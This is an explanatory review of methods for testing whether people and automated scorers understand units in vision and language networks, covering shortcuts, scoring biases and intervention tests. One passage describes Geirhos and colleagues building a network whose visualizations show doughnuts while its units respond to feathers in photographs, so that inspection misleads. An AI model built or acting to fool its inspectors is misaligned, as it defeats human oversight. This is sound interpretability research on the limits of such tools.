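The units were also easier to understand than those in the 2021 study. They came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class with an English name, such as peacock, hot dog or broccoli. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can look for broccoli in the photograph. That participant does understand what the unit responds to, but the network's designers had already decided this when they labelled the training data. The 2021 study used units from the middle of a network, which have no such labels.

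In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the original study, and participants in the control group were right 83% of the time without seeing any visualization. The harmless square often landed on empty background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, the researchers moved it onto a different object or a different part of the same object. People who saw no explanation thus scored 60% in one study and 83% in another on almost the same task, so a raw score means very little without a control group.

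Some later comparisons of visualization methods don't test prediction at all. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of images and rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept. They rated a newer method above MACO. Such ratings are quick to collect, but clear images can still mislead people about the unit.

### Ruling out the wrong photograph

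The original task has a shortcut that the covered-square version lacks, because the original also shows nine images that activate the unit weakly. If these are mostly ears of corn and one of the two queries shows corn, the unit evidently doesn't respond to corn, so the other query must be the right one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows a real trial of this kind, in which it's hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common but easy to see that the unit doesn't respond to corn.

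Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps on two networks, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Both came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, in which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task to compare nine vision models and published more than 130,000 human answers. Colin and colleagues changed only the references, replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. Such images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to.

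If the task measured only understanding of the unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0%; 62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9%; 46 people, 1,840 trials). Both intervals exclude 50%. Participants probably couldn't work out the answer from the queries alone, since Borowski's participants scored close to 50% when they saw no references, although on a different network. Most of the excess over 50% therefore probably comes from the weakly activating references.

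The shortcut raises scores more on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, ResNet-50 is left with 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 with about 26 (they give 27), so the ranking reverses.

Subtraction is a questionable correction, though, because a network with a higher baseline has less room above it. If participants understood every unit of both networks and scored 100% on each, subtraction would still put ViT-B/32 ahead, by 46.4 points to 40. The standard correction for guessing divides by the room available. Suppose that participants know the answer on a share k of the trials, and on the rest do as well as people in the control experiment, whose accuracy is b. Their overall accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

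k = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Colin and colleagues don't make this second calculation, but it needs only the published figures:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy (p) | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references (b) | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference (p − b) | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| k, if guessing gives 50% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| k, with the measured baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

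With the measured baselines, the two networks are nearly tied. The published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, and a half-point change in p shifts k by more than 0.01, so rounding alone could make either network rank first. Colin and colleagues are right that the raw scores can't support the original ranking, but the reversed ranking is no better supported.

The formula assumes that people use elimination only when they don't know the answer. The baselines of 60.0% and 53.6% may also be too low. The control experiment presented nine irrelevant images as examples of what activates the unit, and a participant who took them seriously would sometimes have been misled into choosing the wrong query. People using elimination alone might score higher.

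A participant who notices that corn leaves a unit inactive has learned something true about it, so a defender of the test could fairly call elimination a kind of understanding. But thousands of other things also leave the unit inactive, and a participant who knows only one of them still knows very little about what activates it.

For their own comparison of six models, Colin and colleagues dropped the second photograph. Their participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, or described the feature in words. Participants therefore couldn't answer by elimination, but other shortcuts remained possible. In the clicking task, chance is the image's average activation. Someone who ignored the references and always clicked on the most conspicuous object might well beat that, much as the workers without references beat 50% in 2021.

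### Matching pictures by appearance

A participant who can't use elimination might still choose correctly by picking the query that looks more like the references. The best evidence of how often this would work comes from computer programs that choose by similarity alone.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had a program compare each query with the nine strongly activating references and choose the query that most closely matched any one reference. The program's choices agreed fairly well with crowd workers' choices for units in the early layers of ResNet-50, and less well for units in later layers.

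Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this idea into a score meant to replace human participants. Let f(q, e) be the similarity between a query q and a reference e. To compute it they use DreamSim, a model whose developers trained it to agree with people about which images look alike. For each query, the program averages the similarity to the strongly activating references, does the same for the weakly activating ones, and subtracts:

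Δ(q) = mean of f(q, strong references) − mean of f(q, weak references)

If q⁺ is the query that really does activate the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ( α [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] )

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and α is a constant that controls how quickly the probability moves away from 50%. Suppose one query, a photograph of a dog, has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other query has averages of 0.35 and 0.5. The two values of Δ are 0.3 and −0.15. Their difference is 0.45, which is positive, so the program gives the dog the higher probability. A unit's score is the average of P over 20 trials.

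The researchers fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the units that had such answers. The calculation uses the network under study only to select the images, and the program never forms a hypothesis about what the unit responds to.

Yet it predicts human scores almost as well as the noise in the human data allows. Across models, its scores correlate at 0.98 with people's. Across individual units the correlation is 0.80, and the researchers estimate that no predictor could exceed about 0.82, given the noise in about 30 human answers per unit. Two older similarity measures, which match human judgments of image similarity less closely, reached only about 0.5 and 0.7. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then picked the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring untested units in two networks, and ran the task on these and on random units with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring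 units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

This suggests that the task largely measures visual matching, and two other findings support this. The 2023 study found no meaningful relation between a unit's difficulty and either how concentrated its activation is within an image or how rarely it is active. Also, the units of a ResNet-50 with random weights already score well above chance on the automated measure, although one pass through the training data raises the average to around 0.93. The untrained units presumably score this well because even a random filter responds more to some colours and textures than to others, so the images it responds to most look alike.

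None of this proves that people choose by resemblance. A unit that responds to one clear thing will have exemplars that look alike, and it will also be easy to understand. Resemblance could then predict understanding without causing it. The experiment with 236 new participants can't distinguish between these two explanations, because we would expect its result under either one.

Separating matching from understanding takes trials in which resemblance helps little. The covered-square task comes close, since both options are copies of one photograph. People were right about two thirds of the time on that task, and people who had seen no references achieved most of that success. The comparison isn't clean, because the covered-square task is also harder in other ways, but it suggests that success on the original task comes mostly from matching, with a modest amount of understanding.

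The distinction matters more as researchers rely on the automated score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied it to over 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that using human participants instead would have cost more than a billion dollars. They found that models that classify images more accurately tend to have lower scores. This may mean that better classifiers are harder to understand, or only that their units respond to things that don't look alike. They also hope to train networks to score higher. Such training would reward units that respond most strongly to images that look alike, which may or may not make those units easier for people to understand.

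### Scorers that never read the explanation

Automated tests on language models have a similar weakness, because the way a pipeline builds its test items can reveal the answers. In the fuzzing task, a judge model decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small.

The pipeline cuts passages to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91% of the passages where the feature is active, the peak is on the ninth token, and the marks almost always include that token. In passages where the feature is inactive, the marks go in preset places that almost never include the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language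 models that read the explanations.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software, with some guesswork about the version. If the marks in the inactive passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880, and it would no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the runs. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of where they are, scores 0.969, because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active passages have 1.9.

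OpenAI's data for the simulation score contain a different cue. For each neuron, the released file lists the five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts activation on every token of those five passages, and none anywhere else, has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it never saw the order of the passages. Still, a simulator could beat GPT-4 by telling active passages from inactive ones, without predicting anything about individual words.

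It is harder to establish whether the judges on Neuronpedia exploited such cues. For each judge, only 16 of the stored items Chen examined had a ninth-token mark that pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges rarely followed it. Chen also used a single commercial model to compute simulation scores for 49 features, both on the stored passages and on new ones cut at random places so that position provided no clue. The average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones, though the new passages were also longer and included more random text, which may account for part of the drop. The ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. These results are evidence against taking the level of a score at face value, but much weaker evidence against using scores to rank features.

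On the new passages, Chen also tested the commercial model after shuffling the explanations among the features. Its average score dropped from 0.331 to 0.013, which shows that it had been using the explanations. A small model that Chen trained on the stored passages did much worse on a similar check, because a version trained without any explanations reached 83% of the score of the version trained with them.

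Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Researchers could apply the same standard to human participants, and the no-reference group of 2021 and the control experiment of 2026 already supply part of it. The standard would rule out scores that come from elimination or from guesses based on conspicuous objects, since both work without the right references, but it would not rule out scores that come from visual matching. Someone who matches pictures by appearance needs the right references, so her score would drop if the experimenter shuffled them, even if all she knew about the unit was what its strongest photographs look like.

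## What testing on the strongest activations leaves out

Even when a participant picks the right photograph for the right reason, the result covers only photographs that activate the unit most strongly or most weakly. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes deliberately. The largest study to use their task also looked at less extreme activations.

### Nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether scaling up vision models had made their units easier to understand. Larger networks might have clearer units because they have more of them, so they could give each feature its own unit instead of packing several into one. Training on more data might also help, because models trained this way tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps by relying on the same features people do.

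The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and differed in depth, width and architecture. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, and another was trained to resist small image changes designed to fool a classifier. The researchers sampled 767 units at random and recruited over 1,900 crowd workers, who gave 133,310 answers. They analyzed the 76,000 answers that passed every quality check, which came from about 30 people for each unit and type of reference image.

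With natural exemplars, people chose correctly about 80% of the time on all nine networks. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and none reached the 10 percentage points that the researchers considered practically important. People did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on the almost decade-old GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every network where the team tried both. People did no better on more accurate classifiers, or on networks whose decisions were more like people's. Colin and colleagues later found that ruling out the wrong photograph helps people more on ResNet-50 than on the vision transformer. Small differences between networks are therefore weak evidence in either direction, but there is no sign that scale improves people's accuracy.

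### Less extreme photographs

For each unit, the researchers ranked the roughly one million photographs in a standard training set by activation. They used the top 180 as references and the next 20 as the strongly activating queries, so those queries all came from the top 0.02%.

They then repeated the experiment on two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger collection. The references stayed the same, but the strongly activating query now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one apparently came from the matching percentile at the low end. In a collection of 50,000 images, these percentiles correspond to about the 500th, 2,500th and 7,500th strongest activations. Even the hardest version therefore left out the middle 70% of images.

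Accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, and the first step alone, to the 99th percentile, produced what the researchers call a "drastic drop". They describe this step as a slight increase in difficulty. The change in percentile is small, but in a collection of a million images it moves the queries from around 190th to around 10,000th. With synthetic references, which the researchers tried only on ResNet-50, a harder version of the task brought people's accuracy close to 50%.

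A high score on the original task also didn't identify the units that people would still predict well on harder queries. Accuracy fell for almost every unit, but the size of the fall had little to do with the original score. (By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty. The result is similar for those 63 alone.)

To check whether the harder task was fair, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units. The task would be unfair if a unit's activations formed two separate humps, one for each kind of behaviour, because the references would come from one hump and the queries from the other, and nobody could learn about the second from the first. The researchers found a single hump that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder queries probably belong to the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

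This defence is weaker than it looks, because GoogLeNet wasn't one of the two networks in the harder experiment, and because we can't tell what the images show from the shape of a distribution. The activations for photographs of snow and for photographs of dogs could overlap and form one smooth curve.

The drop could also occur because less extreme photographs differ less in activation, so even someone with a roughly correct idea of the unit would make more mistakes. The experiment can't separate this effect from a change in what the unit responds to. Either way, the 80% describes people's performance at the extremes and overstates it elsewhere.

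### Snow at the top, dogs further down

Photographs of snow and skiing activate neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 most strongly, and dogs and similar animals activate it at lower levels. Someone shown nine ski slopes as references would have no reason to expect the dogs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes this unit and another that responds to different kinds of bird at different levels.

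A researcher could reasonably ignore the dogs if lower activations made no difference to the network. To test whether they did, Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They averaged the two changes to get the channel's impact on each photograph, then calculated how much of the total impact came from the photographs that activated the channel most strongly. If the impact were the same on every photograph, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

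| Photographs, by activation | Number | Share of total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 77% |

The 100 photographs that activate a unit most strongly have between seven and eight times as much impact as 100 average ones, but they account for less than 2% of the total impact. Their share is larger in the last block (2.0%) than in the first layer (0.3%). Some popular methods of writing explanations are based on only the top 15 or top 100 photographs.

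The exact percentages depend on using zero as the replacement value. If a channel normally outputs about 0.4, setting it to zero disturbs the network even on photographs where 0.4 carries no particular information. Replacing the activation with its average would probably shift some of the impact from ordinary photographs to those with extreme activations. The measure also ignores whether the loss rises or falls, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large share of the total. Even so, an explanation of only the top 100 photographs could not cover most of what a channel does unless those photographs mattered many times more than they do here.

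Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog. To predict the unit's activation for a photograph, they multiply each weight by the probability that the photograph shows that concept, then add the results. They use at most ten concepts, fit the weights to the whole range of activations, and estimate the probabilities with SigLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image. They score the descriptions with a separate version of SigLIP, because using the same model for both steps could repeat an error about a word's meaning and inflate the score.

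On 10,000 held-out photographs, these explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of ResNet-50's last block, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method tested. The improvement is large, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the explanations scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the network's loss is unchanged and 0 means the predictions do no better than always using the average activation.

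### The limits of knowing the maximum

In 2023, Robert Geirhos and his co-authors set out to show that even better pictures of what activates a unit most can't guarantee that people will be able to work out how it responds to other inputs. The published version, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024), begins with a network built to deceive.

Researchers connected a unit that responds to feathers and a unit that responds to doughnuts to a new unit, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. For photographs, the classifier blocks the doughnut signal, so the new unit behaves like the feather unit. For synthetic images, it blocks the feather signal, so feature visualization produces a doughnut. Someone who had studied only the visualization would wrongly expect the unit to respond to photographs of doughnuts. The researchers did this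 to a whole layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without any loss of accuracy.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled this similarity so that 0 is the level between photographs of different classes and 1 is the level between photographs of the same class. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher only in the last third. Their unusual colours and textures should cause some difference in the earliest layers, but the difference persisted into layers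 that earlier work associates with parts of objects.

The general argument is mathematical, and applies to any explanation that consists of a unit's extremes. Let f(x) be the unit's activation on input x, and suppose that a reader knows which inputs give the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those two values are. Guessing the midpoint for every input guarantees that

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

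Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the same information can guarantee a smaller error for all inputs, even if the reader knows that a neural network computes f. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes that behaves so differently elsewhere that no guess can guarantee a smaller error for both.

Two units could both output 1 on the same ski slope and 0 on the same blank wall, but on a photograph of a dog, one could output 0.9 and the other 0.1. A reader who sees only the extremes has to make the same guess for both units, and that guess will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A second theorem shows that she isn't even guaranteed to be able to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is roughly what a forced-choice test requires.

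These are worst-case results, and people score 80% on real networks, which shows that real units are not the worst case. Participants also see nine images from each end instead of one. Presumably some regularity that the theorems don't assume helps them. The proofs allow for one such regularity. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, and the reader knows how slowly, the extremes help her tell which end a new image is closer to. Participants who match pictures by appearance make a similar assumption, that images which look alike will have similar activations. The percentile results suggest that this works quite well near the extremes and worse further in.

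### Scores that miss a broad explanation

Testing on extremes also affects which mistakes a score can detect. For example, a hypothetical unit might be active on all 100 photographs of flamingos in a collection of 50,000, and on no others. The explanation "flamingos standing in water" might fit only 50 of them, while "wading birds" might fit all 100 plus 100 photographs of storks and herons. A good score should be lower for both of these explanations than for "flamingos".

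In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two checks. Both start with a list of the inputs that fit the correct explanation. The missing-labels check removes a random half of the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels check adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in each check, both for real units and for idealized ones like the flamingo unit.

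The top-and-random sample contains 25 of the 100 photographs that most strongly activate the flamingo unit and 25 chosen at random from the whole collection, the same mix that Oikarinen and colleagues used.

| Metric | "Flamingos" | "Flamingos standing in water" | "Wading birds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of activating photographs that fit the explanation) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision (share of fitting photographs that activate the unit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
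| Forced choice between a random activating and a random non-activating photograph | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 1.00 | about 0.58 | 1.00 in 95% of samples |
| Correlation, all photographs | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall fails the extra-labels check because "wading birds" scores as well as "flamingos". The forced choice does hardly any better. "Wading birds" can lead to a wrong choice only when the non-activating photograph shows a stork or a heron, which happens about once in 500 trials, and even then a guess is right half the time. In the top-and-random sample, the 25 random photographs usually include no storks or herons. Only correlation over the whole collection clearly penalizes both mistakes.

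Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. They classify the task in the nine-model study as approximately AUC, the forced choice in the table. In the extra-labels check on real units, AUC fell noticeably only 59% of the time, and top-and-random correlation only 60%. The nine-model task is probably even more lenient than AUC, because its weak queries come from the very bottom of the ranking, where storks are unlikely to appear for a flamingo unit.

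These failures mostly affect rarely active units. For idealized units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels check. But SAE features are rarely active by design, and OpenAI computed its simulation scores on a mix of top-activating and random samples. The bias would explain EleutherAI's complaint that simulation is too lenient towards broad explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues think it also explains why an audit of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations found them less accurate than expected from their scores.

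Real explanations go wrong in more systematic ways than random additions and removals, so the team also tried replacing the correct concept with a real broader category, and got essentially the same results. In another experiment, they used units whose correct explanation they already knew, such as those in a network's output layer, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88 out of 1, AUC 0.77 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

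### Crowd workers and ordinary photographs

Most crowdsourced studies of written explanations have shown workers only a unit's strongest photographs and asked whether the description fits. This measures recall, so "wading birds" would get a perfect score. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2025 crowdsourcing study that cut the cost of labelling, instead estimated the correlation over all 50,000 photographs (final version: Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

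Choosing photographs at random would waste most of the workers' time, because a small sample might not contain a single flamingo. The researchers instead use SigLIP to guess which photographs show the concept, and choose more often those that should contribute most to the correlation. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over the whole collection, so every photograph has some chance of selection. The estimate then corrects for the uneven sampling:

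r ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × aᵢ × cᵢ

Here n is the number of sampled photographs, aᵢ is the activation on photograph xᵢ, and cᵢ is the workers' judgement of whether the concept is present. Both aᵢ and cᵢ are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of choosing the photograph is p under even sampling and q under the actual scheme. If the actual scheme makes a photograph 50 times as likely to be chosen, it counts for a fiftieth as much, so the oversampling doesn't bias the result.

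Workers' mistakes are a bigger problem when testing covers the whole range of activations than when it covers only the strongest. The researchers estimate that a worker is wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, one worker labelling all 50,000 photographs for flamingos would produce about 77 correct sightings and almost 11,500 false ones. The researchers therefore combine several answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only about 66%, and two out of three to about 15%, although a majority vote would treat both as a definite yes.

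With both techniques, the team evaluated 1,000 pairs of a unit and an explanation for $2,160, using 180 photographs per pair and three workers per photograph. They estimate that the usual methods would have cost about $90,000. (The $720 of the first version paid for half as many photographs and two workers each.)

The best written explanations had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the activations, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the labels and from limiting each explanation to a single concept. One of the two networks was ResNet-50, on which people chose the right photograph 83% of the time in the forced-choice test. That test used pictures as explanations and units from many layers, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much testing on the strongest activations overstates understanding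 of a network. But the results do show that people can score high on a forced-choice test even when the written explanations of the same network are very poor.

Testing on a wider range of activations also affects which methods score best. Linear explanations scored highest, even when limited to one concept, probably because they were the only ones in the study fitted to all activations. Two recent methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, and the researchers attribute this partly to explanations that fit only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.

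SigLIP was used to help write the winning explanations, choose the photographs and set the prior, which may have biased the test towards those explanations. In the first version of the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues, linear explanations still came first on both networks with a prior that didn't use SigLIP, though by smaller margins.

### A repaired test

A better activation-prediction test would sample inputs from the whole activation range and weight them by how common they are. To include strong activations of rare features, it should divide the range into bands, sample from each, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. It should also include near misses, inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit, like the storks. The AI agents that write explanations in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, already sample across the activation distribution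 and search for contrasting inputs that don't activate the feature.

The explanation should also use examples from the whole range of activations. In the percentile experiment, participants saw only extreme references, so their failure on other photographs doesn't show that those photographs are hard to understand. They might do much better with, say, eighteen photographs spread evenly from the weakest to the strongest activation and shown in order. That experiment would distinguish a unit that people can't understand from one that was badly explained to them.

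For automated tests, the main score could be correlation over the reweighted sample, with each band also reported separately so that readers can see a poor result outside the top band. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) already measures how well labels match a unit within a given range of activation. People could still make forced choices between two photographs, but the photographs would be drawn at random from the whole range. Accuracy would be reported separately for small and large differences in activation. Some pairs should include a near miss, because random pairs alone would rarely show that an explanation is too broad.

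Every score should be compared with the best guesses possible without the explanation. On text, Chen also separates two kinds of success, telling active passages from inactive ones and finding the right words within a passage. This distinction matters most for top-and-random samples. On OpenAI's data, a predictor given only each passage's average activation would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Prediction is still possible on more natural samples. On ordinary text cut at random places, an open model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

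How much each activation band should count depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an alarm for a rare feature may care mainly about strong activations and false alarms, and can accept a poor description of moderate activations. For someone who wants to know what a unit contributes to the network, each input should count in proportion to the unit's effect on the output, and measuring that effect requires changing the unit's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect descriptions based on the most strongly activating inputs to work better for SAE features, which tend to respond to one thing, than for neurons.

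## Whether the unit matters to the model's output, and editing as a test

A unit can respond reliably to dogs' snouts and still have almost no effect on whether the network answers "dog". Its outgoing connections may be weak, other units may carry the same information, or a later layer may cancel its contribution. An activation-prediction test can't reveal any of this. To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

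Such experiments suggest that knowing what activates a unit is only a weak guide to what the unit does. Treating successful intervention as the real test of understanding also has problems, though these results make it tempting.

### Encoded and used

Researchers distinguish between information that a network encodes and information that it uses. A layer encodes the number of objects in a picture if someone could work out that number from the layer's activations. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight and sum the activations. The network uses the number only if its output depends on that information, which a probe can't establish. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as two separate things to explain.

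*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the activations that most affect a model's output aren't always the ones from which information is easiest to read. It studies vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, alongside one extra token that collects the information for the final answer. The researchers copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects strongly affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those tokens and even from background patches, but the network no longer seemed to pass it on to the extra token. The explanation "tracks the number of objects" would therefore fit these tokens best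 in the final layers, where it is least useful for explaining the answer.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar result in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe succeeded equally well at every layer, but interventions were effective only in a small part of the model.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place activation prediction on the lowest rung of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, the rungs are association (whether two things go together), intervention (whether changing one changes the other), and the counterfactual (whether a change would have led to a different output for this particular input). Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. A description's success at predicting when a feature is active on new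 text is therefore evidence of association, but it doesn't establish the feature's causal role.

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on the first two rungs. They drew 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which should have been the most reliable explanations. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total, though OpenAI reported just over 1,000 in its summary.

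For the first rung, they read an explanation such as "days of the week" as a claim that the neuron is active on all days of the week and on nothing else. They then collected two kinds of test sentence. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find omissions, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation. In a manual check, they found more than 95% of the sentences valid and removed the faulty ones.

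On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its explanation (the precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron (the recall). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / 1.14 = 0.56

Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so OpenAI's explanations contained some information. But someone who relied on them would often have been wrong. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but inactive on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", so it may respond more to "on" than to days. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "drastic" and "major" as on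 their opposites. Of 100 explanations with omissions that the team inspected by hand, at least six had missed antonyms.

Recall is low partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, whereas the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. Faint activations on hundreds of unrelated words would therefore lower recall a lot but correlation only a little.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so an explanation scoring 0.95 is no safer to rely on than one scoring 0.8. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score may fail to rank cases within such a narrow range. Explanations in that range may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

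Top-and-random scoring rarely catches an explanation that is too broad, like "wading birds" for the flamingo unit. Huang and colleagues calculate the odds for OpenAI's ten passages, five of each kind. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and that its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the passages. If n% of passages contain it, a random passage lacks it with probability 1 − n/100, and all five lack it with that probability to the fifth power. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

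1 − (1 − n/100)⁵ ≈ 5n/100

or about 5n% when n is small. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, n is 0.1, and the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. To have an even chance, one would need about 700 random passages instead of five. In practice the odds are probably somewhat better, since the five strongest passages all mention 2000 and may well mention 2001 too. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by generating test sentences from the explanation itself, so that about half of them would contain "2001".

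### Swapping one activation for another

For the second rung, the audit used interchange interventions. The researchers run the model on one input, the source, and record the activation of the unit they are studying. They then run the model on a different input, the base, but overwrite the unit's activation with the recorded value. If the unit carries the concept in its explanation, the output should change to the one that the source would have produced. In symbols, the intervention succeeds for base b and source s if

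τ(M with a set to z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the model, a is the unit, z is its activation on the source, and τ picks out the part of the output that matters, such as the next word. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which this holds.

One example is a neuron with the explanation "years", tested on the prompt "The year after Y is". The base prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model normally completes with 2024, and the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is". The researchers copy the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the answer doesn't depend on this neuron alone. If it answers "Tuesday", the neuron has an effect, but not the one its explanation implies. Switching the neuron off couldn't separate the first outcome from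 the third as clearly, because in both cases the answer might just get worse.

A single neuron could easily fail this test because other neurons also encode the year. Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing one neuron was enough, so they swapped whole groups of neurons. They took a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, and wrote two tasks for each. One task is to complete "The capital of Canada is", and another is to convert miles to kilometres. For each task they used 256 pairs of inputs, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

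In each layer they selected neurons by three methods: at random, by how well OpenAI's method had scored an explanation naming the concept, and by how closely the neurons' measured activations on the test inputs tracked the concept. On most tasks, editing the neurons selected by their explanations had about the same effect as editing random ones. It had more effect only for numbers, and even there much less than editing the neurons selected by measured activation.

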